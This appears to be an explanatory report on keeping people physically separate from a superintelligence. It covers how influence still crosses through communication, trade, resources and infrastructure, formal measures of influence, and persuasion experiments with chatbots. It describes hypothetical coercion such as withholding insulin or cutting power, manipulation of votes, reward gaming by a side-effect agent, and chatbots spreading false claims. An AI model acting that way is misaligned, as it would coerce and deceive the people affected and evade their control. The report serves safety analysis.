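# How an AI Could Influence People It Is Physically Separated From

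## Plans to keep people and an AI apart, and what can still cross the line

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. No publicly known system fits that description. Programs that beat everyone at one kind of task are common, and *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (Sotos, 2021) calls them savants to distinguish them from superintelligences. Examples include pocket calculators and programs that predict how proteins fold.

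Writers who expect a superintelligence have suggested many ways of living beside it. Some of these proposals would keep the AI out of a territory where people live. In this report, such an arrangement is called a separation, and the boundary is the line around the territory, including every point where something can cross it. The people inside would keep their own government and have none of the AI's machines on their streets. But hardly any population supplies all its own food, fuel, medicine and news, so messages, goods, water and power would still cross the boundary, and an AI outside might control some of them.

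### Why a stronger party might withdraw

Suppose one party could overpower another whenever it chose, and promises not to. An insincere party could just as easily make that promise, so the weaker party cannot tell whether it is sincere. The weaker party therefore has reason to arm, to hide things, and perhaps to strike while it still can. The stronger party knows this, so it has reason to act first. The two may end up in a fight that neither wanted, even if the promise was sincere.

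Withdrawal helps because people can look for an AI's machines with patrol boats and satellite pictures, even if they have no reliable way to inspect its plans. Once the machines have gone, bringing them back takes time and is likely to be noticed, so the stronger party can no longer seize control suddenly and the weaker party would have some warning.

The stronger party also gives something up by withdrawing, which makes the gesture harder to fake. This second benefit is doubtful for a superintelligence, since the land it gives up might be worth very little to it. The warning is a more reliable benefit, but it covers only harms that require physical presence.

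### What a demilitarized zone forbids

States have long used the same method in demilitarized zones, where they agree to keep armed forces and military installations out of a stretch of land. Under the law of armed conflict, warring parties that create such a zone should normally withdraw combatants and mobile weapons, make no hostile use of the fixed installations that remain, ensure that nobody inside commits acts of hostility, and stop work linked to the military effort. Police may stay to keep order.

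The Åland Islands, a Finnish archipelago in the Baltic, are a demilitarized zone with towns and ferries, unlike the nearly empty strip between the two Koreas. They had 30,117 inhabitants in 2021, according to *The special status of the Åland Islands*, from Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs. Tiilikainen, in *Åland in European security policy*, traces the demilitarization to the end of the Crimean War, when an appendix to the 1856 Treaty of Paris forbade Russia, which then held the islands, to fortify them or keep forces there. Ten states signed a further convention in 1921 that prohibits military, naval and air installations, bases of operation, and anything else built for military purposes. But ships have a right of innocent passage, and Finland may send troops if keeping order strictly requires it.

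The ban on forts does not restrict the islands' civilian government, telecommunications or electricity supply. The 1856 terms barred Russian forts but left Russian rule in place until 1917. Today, according to the ministry, Åland's own parliament makes the law on schools, health care, policing, the post, radio and television, while Finnish law governs the courts, customs and state taxes. Most of Finland's telecommunication lines ran across the islands when Tiilikainen wrote. In November 2024 Åland's energy commission listed the future of the power cable to Sweden among its strategic questions. It also asked whether the islands should prepare to run with no link to Sweden or mainland Finland in an emergency, as the Government of Åland records in *PM Sverigekabeln* (2025), a memorandum on the cable.

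The arrangement has proved durable as a way of keeping soldiers out. Tiilikainen expected the demilitarized zone to survive if Finland joined NATO, and it did when Finland joined in 2023. Peifer (2026), in *Why Norway and Finland Should Preserve Two of Europe's Most Important Demilitarized Zones*, argues for keeping both Åland's status and that of Svalbard, a Norwegian archipelago in the Arctic. But Åland's status depends on several roughly comparable states, each with reasons to object to a breach, whereas people facing a single superintelligence might have no third party to call on.

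### Two proposals for living apart

In one of the twelve scenarios in *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2017) imagines a future Earth divided into three kinds of zone. Machine zones hold robot-run factories and computing facilities and have no biological life. In mixed zones, computers, robots, humans and hybrids of all three live together. The inhabitants of human-only zones ban machines with general intelligence at or above human level, as well as technologically enhanced organisms. *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, Conn's (2017) summary for the Future of Life Institute, attributes the peace in this scenario to property rights.

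Property rights alone keep the zones apart. The many competing superintelligences that own most of the machine zones have agreed on a single rule, the protection of private property, which covers humans too. Groups of people created the human-only zones by agreeing to forbid the sale of property there to non-humans. Life inside is richer than today's, with little poverty and cures for most present diseases. Tegmark compares the inhabitants to the Amish and describes their economy as "rather decoupled" from that of the machines, which have little effect on it apart from the occasional useful technology that people can understand and reproduce.

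Tegmark doubts that this would last. The balance among the superintelligences might fail if some of them merged or the smartest took over. He also sees no clear reason why machines that need nothing from people should keep respecting their property. Even if they did, he argues, the zones could still shrink. An AI could persuade landowners in the mixed zones to sell in return for a life of luxury. In the human-only zones, where the law forbids such sales, it could entice people to campaign to change the law. He notes that even a committed opponent of machines might sell some land to save a sick child.

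In that last case the AI breaks no rule and sends only an offer across the boundary. Real places have similar laws with the same weakness. On Åland, a person needs the right of domicile to own land or run a business, but the ministry notes that the Åland Government can grant exemptions. Anyone who can persuade the people who grant exemptions, or the people who elect them, can get around the rule without trespassing.

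In 2025 mkualquiera, a pseudonymous author on the forum LessWrong, argued that separation might come about without property law to maintain it. On this view, an AI's economy would soon become too fast and strange for people to take part in. The AI would come to want things that humans do not value, which the author gives deliberately meaningless names such as "hyperwaffles". Its machines would move to orbit, the deep ocean or the asteroids, where computing is easier. People would go on trading food, care, crafts and services with one another, and after some generations it might seem to them that superintelligence had never happened. The author calls this end state the separation equilibrium, and thinks the greater danger is in trying to force the AI to stay inside the human economy.

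The post offers only analogies with black holes and isolated ecosystems, with no model or data. One reader asked why the AI would leave alone the resources that people need, and why people would survive while it was still working out what it wanted, since it might block the Sun for some years to gain computing power. The author conceded most of this, saying that the equilibrium describes a possible end state but not how to reach it, that the transition would be extremely dangerous, and that the best course would be to avoid building a superintelligence at all.

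Another reader observed that if the AI also valued things people use, those things would flow out and never return, so the AI would not really be isolated. The author agreed that this would be competition, and named three conditions under which the model fails: the AI is short of resources early on, something irreplaceable exists only in human territory, or the AI's goals require consuming what humans value. The author thought these conditions unlikely because space holds far more material than Earth does. The reader answered that Earth's material is easier to reach for an AI that starts there, and that satisfying "higher" values has so far taken a lot of farming and strip-mining. The author replied that Earth makes up only 0.0003% of the solar system's mass-energy, so people would gain time if they were even slightly harder to take apart than everything else.

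The claim that separation would give people more time is much weaker than the claim that it would produce an equilibrium. The objectors have the stronger argument about resources, because a large supply elsewhere gives an AI no reason to leave the small supply nearby alone, unless something makes the nearby supply difficult or risky to take.

When asked whether the departed AI would cure no diseases and never watch people or interfere, the author replied that it could hand over cures with almost no effort. It would probably watch human activity from a distance. It would also have a motive to head off pandemics and climate disasters, since desperate people might attack its systems and helping them would be an easy way to reduce that risk. The AI would therefore still affect a good deal of what happens in the territory it left, by observing people and choosing which of their disasters to prevent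 in order to keep them calm.

### Presence and influence

Both proposals limit the AI's presence, meaning its machines, installations or agents inside the territory. The inhabitants presumably care about its influence, meaning the difference its choices make to what happens to them. Removing the AI's presence often reduces its influence, since an army that leaves can no longer search houses. But the AI still has influence whenever a choice it makes outside the territory affects the people inside.

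Sotos argues that a mind that can neither communicate with the world nor physically handle it cannot affect anyone's life, however clever or ill-disposed it may be. A mind alters the world only through equipment he calls peripheral systems, such as weapons and laboratories. He includes words among these systems, partly because doctors count the loss of speech as part of locked-in syndrome, the condition of a conscious patient who cannot move, and partly because words visibly change things. His example is Thomas Paine's pamphlet *Common Sense*, which helped bring on the American Revolution in 1776 even though most of the people it stirred had never met Paine.

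If words are a means of acting on the world, an AI that keeps its machines out of a territory but still talks to the people there has one instrument left in it. Experiments are still needed to show how strong that instrument is. Sotos draws a fairly hopeful conclusion from his scheme. He argues that because harm has to pass through some instrument, people can protect themselves by limiting what the instruments can do, without having to outthink the mind that uses them. But he warns that the systems that produce and move food, water, energy and information are poorly protected, because they are connected to the internet without the safeguards that surround nuclear weapons.

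In a footnote, he sets aside a mind's power consumption and waste, which matter more to a plan for separation than they did to his argument. A large AI would need a great deal of electricity and would have to get rid of the heat, so even if it never communicated with people, it could warm a bay, drain an aquifer or, in the extreme case, dim the sunlight.

Effects like these are incidental influence, meaning that the party causing them did not intend them. Intended influence need not be hostile; sending medicine to keep people calm is one example. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that catastrophic harm requires neither hostility nor any intent to harm. In one of the slower routes they describe, people hand over more and more decisions and their institutions come to rely on the AI, until little human control remains. They add that delegation alone does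 not amount to this, since people may keep the right to decide, the ability to replace the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

The inhabitants' reserves matter as much as the AI's intentions. Their dependence is how much they would lose if something supplied from outside stopped. When dependence is high, a careless decision can do the same damage as a malicious one, but an agreement that forbids only manipulation or attack would cover only the malicious one.

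### Four channels and one island

Suppose a superintelligence commits to staying at least 200 km from an island of a million people, and keeps that commitment. A cargo ship travelling at 37 km an hour would take more than five hours to cover that distance, long enough for people to notice it and raise an alarm, but a message through an optical cable would take about a thousandth of a second.

Four things still cross the line. A data link lets the islanders ask the AI questions and get answers. Ships bring medicines made in the AI's factories. A power cable supplies much of the island's electricity from a grid the AI runs. The AI's offshore control room also sets the gates of a dam on the island's one large river. The islanders own the dam, but the 200 km rule does not specify whether a gate motor controlled by the AI counts as one of the AI's machines.

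Each of these stands for a channel, a route by which influence crosses the boundary. The data link is communication, and the medicines are trade. The river is a resource flow, something the islanders draw on without necessarily buying it. The cable is shared infrastructure, a technical system that both sides use but only one runs. These categories overlap a little, since people also buy electricity. Any of the four can carry influence of either kind.

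| Channel | On the island | Intended influence | Incidental influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication | Data link | The AI argues for a change to the island's constitution | Pupils who use the AI for schoolwork absorb its sense of which subjects matter |
| Trade | Medicines | The AI holds back insulin until the council signs a contract | The AI drops an old drug because it wants the factory for something else |
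| Resource flows | River | The AI lowers the water before a vote | The AI evens out the releases to spare the dam, and the lower fields miss their spring flood |
| Shared infrastructure | Power cable | The AI cuts the current during a dispute | A software change offshore blacks out the hospitals |

The AI stays 200 km away in all eight cases. For the farmer on the lower fields, the two entries for the river may be impossible to tell apart.

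The channels also strengthen one another. Tegmark's parent with the sick child faces a message and a medicine together, and neither alone would have persuaded the parent. On the island, the same thing could happen slowly. Cheap electricity comes through the cable for ten years, the islanders close their own power station because it loses money, and the engineers who ran it retire. When a polite suggestion about fishing rights then arrives over the data link, the council can't ignore it as it could have in the first year, because the island now depends on the cable for power.

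## What it would mean for no influence to cross

The islanders can check a 200 km exclusion rule with patrol boats. To check a rule against influence, they would first have to decide what counts as influence and how much of it to accept.

### Influence as a change in probabilities

Let X be the AI's choice and Y the outcomes the islanders care about, such as who wins an election, how many people fall ill and whether the constitution survives. X could be a message, a price, a setting of the dam gates, or a policy for choosing these. Luck and the islanders' own decisions also affect Y, so each choice by the AI leads to a range of possible outcomes with different probabilities. The AI's influence is the change in those probabilities when X takes a different value and everything else starts out the same.

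A standard measure of such a change is the total variation distance (TV). To find it, take every event that someone could describe using the list, work out its probability under each of the two choices, and keep the largest difference. The result is 0 if both choices give the same probabilities and 1 if they lead to outcomes that never overlap. If the council signs a fishing treaty with probability 40% after one message and 46% after another, the AI's influence is at least 0.06. A separation holds to degree e if, for every pair of choices x and x′ open to the AI,

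TV( P(Y | do(X = x)), P(Y | do(X = x′)) ) ≤ e.

The "do" means that someone sets the choice from outside, as in an experiment. This matters because an AI that forecasts storms well will send more warnings in weeks with more shipwrecks, even though the warnings do not cause the wrecks. Complete separation means e = 0.

A list of what the AI must not influence has to leave out most of the world, because any action rearranges particles and the differences grow over time. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) make this point in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, which looks for ways to design an AI that leaves the world mostly as it was. They suggest describing the world by a huge number of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange, and treating two worlds as the same if all the variables match. One of their measures of impact is the largest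 change in the probability of any single combination of values. This measure can be near zero even when the AI's choice completely changes which combinations can occur. Suppose the probability is spread evenly over a million combinations and the AI's choice moves all of it to a million different ones. No single combination's probability changes by more than one in a million, but the total variation distance between the two distributions is 1, its maximum.

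They also imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter gets apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice partly for that reason, and Alice wins. Armstrong and Levinstein look for changes that someone could predict beforehand, so they would not call this high impact. This works as long as the AI can't predict the effect any better than people can. An AI that knew whether apricots would help Alice or Bob on a given morning could choose the menu to help the candidate it preferred. For a superintelligence, X therefore has to range over policies that use everything the AI knows, because it might deliberately cause effects that humans could cause only by accident.

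### Three related definitions

Computer security has a strict definition of zero influence, which *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) called noninterference. When Ann and Bob share a computer, Ann does not interfere with Bob if nothing she does affects what he sees. *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (Rushby, 1992) states this as a test in which the machine runs a sequence of commands, then runs it again with Ann's commands deleted. The machine passes if, for every possible sequence, Bob's results are the same in both runs. If Ann creates a new file on such a machine and Bob looks for it, he is still told that no such file exists.

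Engineers can prove that a machine has this property, noninterference. Rushby showed that it holds for every possible sequence of commands if the machine's individual steps meet three conditions. But the proof needs a complete model of the machine, and nobody has a complete model of an island. Goguen and Meseguer also exclude whatever users learn outside the system and anything users can infer from information they are allowed to have.

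Permitted channels are harder to handle, because noninterference fails as soon as one permitted message makes a difference. In Rushby's example, an encryption device takes in readable messages and passes their contents through an encryption unit, while their address headers go around the unit through a bypass so that the network can read them. The input side affects the output side, and the designers want to show that it does so only through the encryption unit and the bypass. Rushby defines this property, building on work by Haigh and Young, but notes that specifying what the unit and the bypass must do is a separate problem. Similarly, the islanders might prove that everything the AI sends goes through a screening office and still not know how the screened messages affect people.

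Andrew Critch's *«Boundaries», Part 3a* starts from living things and divides the world into the inside of a system, its environment, and a boundary with two parts: a passive part through which the system perceives and an active part through which it acts. Infiltration is influence that gets in without passing through perception. Critch measures it by how much the environment's present state would help predict the system's next inner state and actions, given the system's present inner state and boundary. With no infiltration, a system's behaviour depends only on its own state and what it perceives. Critch does not count every crossing as a violation. If two single-celled organisms open up to exchange DNA, each by its own decision rule, neither has violated the other.

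Everything on the island's data link reaches people through their eyes and ears, so an AI that chose every word they read could have an infiltration of zero. If the power cable counts as part of the passive boundary, an AI that cuts the current could also have an infiltration of zero. A commenter on *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, a plain-language account of Critch's definition, objects that it helps little to know that an attacker can come in only through the known openings. This objection is serious for a separation, where the openings exist by agreement.

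Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, wanted to measure how far a company can steer the people who use its platform. Take one action open to the company, such as a new way of ranking videos. For each user, compare behaviour with and without the action, and average the differences over all users. Performative power is the largest average that any available action would produce:

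P = max over actions f of the average over users u of E[ dist( z(u), z_f(u) ) ],

where z(u) is what user u does now, z_f(u) is what the same user would do after action f, and E averages over chance. An investigator can estimate this without understanding the market or the company's aims, and the measured effect of any single action gives a lower bound. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a later survey, notes that the measure serves both to forecast what a platform could do and to assess what it has done.

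Performative power comes closest to influence as defined above, because it compares what people do under different actions and yields a number. Its weakness is that it averages over people, so an AI that changed one council member's mind, and through that member's vote the constitution, would score about one in a million on a measure of the islanders' opinions. The score also depends on which people, actions and kinds of difference the investigator picks.

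Hardt and colleagues also studied what increases or reduces performative power, using a model in which people adapt to a company's predictions to get better treatment. In the model, personalised treatment increases the power, while competition and outside options reduce it. Two companies with perfectly interchangeable services can both end up with no performative power. Under a monopoly, people will put up with as much trouble as the service is worth to them to keep it, and islanders who depend on one superintelligence are much closer to a monopoly than to competition.

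### Why a limit on data is a weak limit on effect

One way to weaken the data link is to severely limit how much data it can carry. The mutual information between the AI's choice X and the outcomes Y, written I and given here in nats, measures how much knowing X would help someone predict Y. One yes-or-no answer can carry at most one bit, or about 0.69 nats. If the link is the AI's only route to the island, I cannot exceed the information that passes through the link, so capping the data also caps I.

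Two standard facts connect I to influence, and *Rounds vs Communication Tradeoffs for Maximal Independent Sets* (2022), a paper in theoretical computer science, lists both in an appendix. Mutual information is an average, over the AI's choices, of the divergence D between the outcome probabilities after that choice and the overall outcome probabilities. Pinsker's inequality states that the total variation distance between two distributions is at most √(D/2). Since an average of square roots never exceeds the square root of the average,

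average shift ≤ √(I/2).

*A note on Sarnak processes* (2024) derives the same bound under a convention that doubles all the distances. To hold the average shift to 5%, the islanders would have to keep I below 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 nats. One yes-or-no answer can carry about 139 times that much.

Suppose the islanders limit the link to one bit a week, so that every Friday the AI sends either "storm" or "clear". A year of these messages contains less data than the word "weather" at eight bits a letter. Suppose also that in weeks when the sky looks doubtful, the AI sends each message half the time, regardless of the real weather. The fishing fleet stays in port with probability 90% after "storm" and 10% after "clear". The mutual information is then 0.37 nats, for which the bound permits an average shift of 43 percentage points. The actual shift is 40 points, from 50% overall to either 90% or 10%.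 Separation to degree e restricts the gap between the two messages, which is 80 points here.

One bit has such a large effect because the islanders have tied a large decision to it. A false warning on the day of a referendum could keep the outer villages from voting. Accurate warnings have effects too, since young fishermen who have relied on them for ten years may never learn to read the sky. By contrast, the AI could send a million films without changing the island if nobody watched them. Limiting data reduces the number of different messages the AI can send, but each message can still affect the island as much as before.

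The bound also applies to an average, which rare messages hardly affect. If the AI sends an alarm in one week out of 2,000, or about once every 38 years, the link carries an average of only about 0.0043 nats a week. That is within the 5% limit, but the whole island might evacuate when the alarm comes.

Small amounts also accumulate. A link that keeps to 0.005 nats every week can carry 0.26 nats in a year, which raises the bound to 36% for the year's outcomes taken together. *Pinsker's inequality for adapted total variation* (Beiglböck and Zona, 2025) studies a stricter distance, which matches two processes step by step without using knowledge of later steps. For a process of n steps, its bound is √n times looser than Pinsker's, and the paper shows that nobody can improve the constant. To guarantee 5% on this stricter distance over 52 weekly steps, the islanders would have to limit the whole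 year's information to about 0.0001 nats.

### Compared with what?

Separation to degree e compares every choice the AI could make with every other. People more often want to know whether one particular act influenced them, and for that they need a baseline to compare with what actually happened. The baseline could be a world where the AI never existed, one where it now falls silent, or one where it keeps supplying what it supplied before.

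These can give opposite answers. For example, once the island has closed its own power station, its hospitals might have a 99% chance of keeping their power through the winter if the AI keeps supplying it, and a 40% chance if the cable goes dead. If the AI had never existed, the old station would still be running and the chance would be 98%. These figures are invented. The table gives the AI's influence on the hospitals in percentage points.

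| What the AI does | Compared with an AI that never existed | Compared with an AI that falls silent | Compared with continued supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the current on | 1 | 59 | 0 |
| Cuts the current | 58 | 0 | 59 |

Armstrong and Levinstein use as their baseline a world where nobody ever successfully turned the AI on. Measured against that world, the AI has almost no influence while it keeps the current on, even though the island can no longer do without it. If the baseline is silence, cutting off the hospitals' power counts as no influence. If the baseline is continued supply, the AI can build up the island's dependence for decades and score zero every year. The 59 points between keeping the current on and cutting it measure that dependence.

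Researchers who try to train AI agents to avoid side effects have run into the same difficulty. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) tested several baselines on a simple learning agent in small simulated grids. When they penalised irreversible departures from the starting state, the agent took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt before a diner could eat it. When they instead measured departures from a world in which the agent had done nothing from the start, the agent earned a reward for saving a vase from the end of the belt, then put it back to be smashed, because the vase would have broken without the agent. An AI held to this second baseline on the island would have a reason to cure a disease and later let it return.

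Krakovna and colleagues prefer to compare each action with doing nothing at that one step, which removes the incentive to put the vase back. By itself, this comparison misses delayed effects. If the agent sets a vase on the belt and it breaks two steps later, the broken vase is by then part of the baseline. The remedy is to project what would follow from the action and from doing nothing, then compare the two. The closing of the island's power station is a delayed effect of this kind, spread over ten years, so the comparison would include it only if someone predicted it in the first year.

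*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) adds that doing nothing is not always safe. For example, an AI that controls a dam's gates could cause harm by doing nothing during a flood. The choice of baseline is still open. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) considers the same options and chooses the step-by-step one. For the islanders, silence has a practical advantage as a baseline because they can disconnect a channel for a week and see what happens, whereas nobody can observe the island as it would have been if the AI had never existed.

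### Influence with no traffic

Now suppose the islanders cut every channel but still know that a superintelligence is 200 km away. Some parents see no point in training their children as engineers when the AI could do the work much better, and they hope it will one day offer to. The council drops a law against trading with the AI because members fear how it might react. Say the law would have had a 60% chance of passing if the AI had never existed, but had a 45% chance because it does. The AI has sent nothing and may not know about the vote.

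Compared with a world without the AI, that is an influence of 15 points. But the vote would have gone the same way whatever the AI chose to do that week, so the influence is zero under the definition based on its choices. Both figures are correct, but the remedies differ. If the fear comes from something the AI did earlier, such as cutting the power once in the third year, that act was a choice and is still influencing people. If the fear comes only from what people know a superintelligence could do, a rule about the AI's conduct will reduce the 15 points only if it also changes what people expect.

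Armstrong and Levinstein noticed this problem in their own setting and suggested sealing the AI off so that people could not tell whether it was running. Any visible effect would then come from its decisions rather than its "mere existence". An AI cannot be hidden in this way if its neighbours have signed an agreement with it.

People already change their behaviour because of what they expect much simpler systems to do. Hardt and colleagues describe video creators who change the length, type or description of their work to suit how they think a platform will rank it. But these creators know something about the platform, whereas people who had never heard of the AI could not fear it.

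The commenter who objected to Critch's definition suggests that a mind trying hard to understand its surroundings might build a model of them so elaborate that the model starts to steer the mind, even though no message has arrived. This is speculative for humans, but the same kind of influence can occur in a more ordinary way when a council spends its meetings guessing what the AI would want.

### Keeping deliberation apart from competition

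Perhaps people need to keep out only the influence that distorts how they decide what they want. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed decoupling deliberation from competition. Deliberation, as he uses the word, includes thinking, learning about the world, talking and settling disagreements. Competition includes making money, running political campaigns, advertising and fighting wars. He fears that as AI speeds up competition, people will adopt whatever ideas and machines help them win, and will become people they would not have chosen to be.

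Christiano would have AIs compete on people's behalf while the people think. In his example, Alice and Bob each have an AI that earns money, fights and keeps them safe while they take as long as they like to decide what they want. They then tell their AIs how to use what the AIs have gained. In the terms used above, Y is the conclusion that Alice and Bob reach, X is everything that happens in the competition, and the aim is to keep e small. Pausing competition would be another answer, but it would halt economic development as well as war. Christiano's plan relies on the AIs doing what Alice and Bob intend, which people living beside an untrusted superintelligence could not take for granted.

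Wei Dai, who has long written about these problems on LessWrong, doubted that deliberation would go well under such protection. He suggested that it may have got as far as it did only because of competition. The standards of reasoning that came out of the European Enlightenment spread largely by conquest, or because other societies adopted them to avoid conquest or raise their living standards. Without that pressure, Dai argued, standards might drift as fashions in clothing do, because people hold beliefs partly to signal things about themselves. Christiano had already written that competition serves as a check on people's sanity and that removing it frightened him. But he saw little evidence for permanent decline, and noted that insecure property and threats of violence play a large part in many scenarios where societies slide backwards.

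Dai answered with examples of decline already happening, including personal attacks in local policy debates and acquaintances who were certain an election had been stolen. These are weak evidence for the objection, since they come from a society with plenty of political and economic competition. But they do suggest that protection from outside influence would not be enough to keep people reasoning well.

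The two also made different guesses about how much of the future's potential value people might lose by deliberating badly. Dai thought they might easily lose more than half. Christiano guessed 10% from failures that the wisest people alive could avoid, and another 10% from harder ones. He thought the main danger in the easier group was that people could permanently lock in a mistaken view, and he leaned towards restricting some kinds of binding commitment.

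Christiano concedes that persuasion does not fit his scheme. People need to talk to one another to deliberate, and they learn from good arguments made by those who believe them. But in the same conversations, each side can filter what it says, mislead the other, and play on the other's fears. Total variation does not distinguish a sound argument from a trick, since both can move opinion by the same amount. Islanders who insisted on e = 0 for their opinions would have to refuse both. Christiano also does not think that AIs which do what their operators intend would solve the problem.

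He offers two partial remedies. Alice and Bob could agree not to manipulate each other or race ahead, though Dai complained that almost nobody is working out how to define manipulation or enforce such a promise. Alternatively, they could deliberate separately, perhaps for a very long time. They might still deal with each other in the meantime, but they could not really learn from each other, and either might have turned hostile by the time they met again.

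## Experiments on persuasion by conversation alone

Researchers can study the data link more directly than the island's other channels, because a chatbot in an experiment can only write. In a typical trial, people rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discuss it by text with a chatbot that argues for it, and then rate it again. A comparison group either has no conversation or chats about something neutral. Researchers assign people to the groups at random, so the difference between the groups' final ratings measures the argument's effect. A shift of 10 points means that people who chatted with the persuasive chatbot rated their agreement 10 points higher, on average, than the comparison group did.

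### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trials of this kind. In these trials, 19 language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, argued for 707 political positions in conversations with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but the conversations lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes on average. On average, the chatbots shifted opinion by 9.4 points.

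Conversation was more persuasive than a written statement. A 200-word argument by GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, moved readers 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model moved people 3.6 points more than that.

The team then looked at what made some chatbots more persuasive than others. Larger models did better, but ten times as much computing in training went with a gain of only 1.6 points. Post-training, in which developers adjust a model's behaviour after its main training, mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size, from August 2024 and March 2025, differed by 3.5 points. The team also trained a separate model to predict which of a dozen or more draft replies would change a person's mind most, and sent that one. This raised a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, level with the older GPT-4o.

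The instructions given to a model also affected how persuasive it was. Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible shifted opinion by 8.3 points, while those told to concentrate on facts and evidence shifted it by 10.6. Some methods that psychologists favour, including moral reframing (recasting an argument in terms of the listener's own values), did worse than the simple instruction. Across instructions, each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

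Knowing about the listener made surprisingly little difference. The researchers gave some models a person's starting opinion and the reasons for it, and trained others on details such as age and party, but on average this added 0.4 points to the persuasive effect. If islanders had banned personal files to stop the models of 2025 from tailoring arguments to each of them, the ban would have reduced that effect by less than half a point.

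### AI against expert persuaders

These figures do not show whether a chatbot is more dangerous than a persuasive human, whom the islanders would presumably let in. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. Three of the experiments concerned ten UK policy positions. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a person or one of six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

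The human persuaders were skilled and had incentives to do well. To find talented amateurs, the researchers ran a three-week tournament with 1,154 people and kept roughly the best tenth. They also recruited 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions, and let the debaters choose the ten positions. Finally, they hired fundraising canvassers at £140 an hour, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The best performers in every expert group won prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group shifted opinion and how much further the AI shifted it.

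| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from the tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the topics | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | 8 more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

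The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them. It also showed them how much each of their past conversations had shifted the other person's view, and what the AI would have written in their place at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more facts, but their gain in persuasiveness was small enough to be due to chance.

The highest of the team's 318 estimates for individual human persuaders, for a coached debater, was still 4 points below the AI's. Of the people who began by opposing a position, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with between 24% and 34% for the various human groups. Under the earlier definition, replacing a human persuader with an AI raised the probability that an opponent would switch to support by about 0.16, at least for the answer given that day.

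All of these persuaders were strangers to the people they wrote to. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the AI may not be more persuasive than friends or doctors whom people already trust. On an island, those would be the AI's main rivals. Humans might also be more persuasive face to face, although the evidence the researchers cite from video suggests only a small advantage.

### Slowing the AI down

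The AI's most obvious advantage was speed. It wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, whereas a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. The 2026 team tested whether speed explained the result by holding the AI to human pace in some conversations, with messages of about 55 words that arrived after about 92 seconds.

At that pace, the AI was about as persuasive as the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a margin of about 1.7 either way. It was 4.2 points less persuasive than the unrestricted AI and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Participants also rated its arguments as much weaker and said they had learned much less, while their sense of being understood fell only about half as much.

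The researchers conclude that the AI wins by supplying more information. That explains a good deal, since the number of claims closely predicted persuasiveness across all their groups of humans and AIs. But the coached debaters made only between four and five claims per conversation and moved people as far as the slowed AI did with 12. Each of their claims must have been more persuasive, or they did something else that the count doesn't capture. The experiment also changed message length and delay together, so it can't show which mattered more.

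The limit removed more than four-fifths of the AI's words but less than a third of its effect, leaving it as persuasive as championship-level debaters. This is consistent with the earlier point that limiting an AI's data only weakly limits its effect. Unlike a debater, who can talk to only one person at a time, an AI held to a debater's pace in each conversation could still hold a million conversations at once. A throughput cap in an agreement would therefore have to cover the number of conversations as well as their speed.

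### True and false arguments

Many of the claims that made the chatbots persuasive were wrong. In the 2025 trials, Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to check 466,769 claims, after comparing some of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims accurate. But when the team told the newer GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The team also estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would shift opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who disagreed at the start, but that 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average version.

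The errors seem to be a by-product of saying more. When the researchers told one model to make up facts, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. An honest AI might be nearly as persuasive as a dishonest one. If so, a ban on lying over the data link would only slightly reduce an AI's ability to persuade.

Islanders also could not reliably enforce the ban by judging for themselves whether they were being lied to. In the 2026 experiments, people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of that partner's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match).

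Chatbots can weaken or strengthen people's belief in conspiracy theories. Costello, Pennycook and Rand used them in 2024 to talk people out of such beliefs. Costello and colleagues then reported in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) that chatbots can also talk people into them. Debunking now has a fair amount of evidence behind it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, cite a review of nine trials in which chatbots reduced belief by 0.45 standard deviations on average. A standard deviation (SD) measures how widely people's answers spread, so it allows comparisons between studies that use different scales.

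A data link that can carry a false belief to the island can also carry a correction, if somebody sends one. In ordinary politics, two campaigns with equally good chatbots might largely cancel each other out. People in these trials heard only one side, so the results apply fairly well to an island connected by cable to a single superintelligence, but poorly to a contested election.

### Donations and advice

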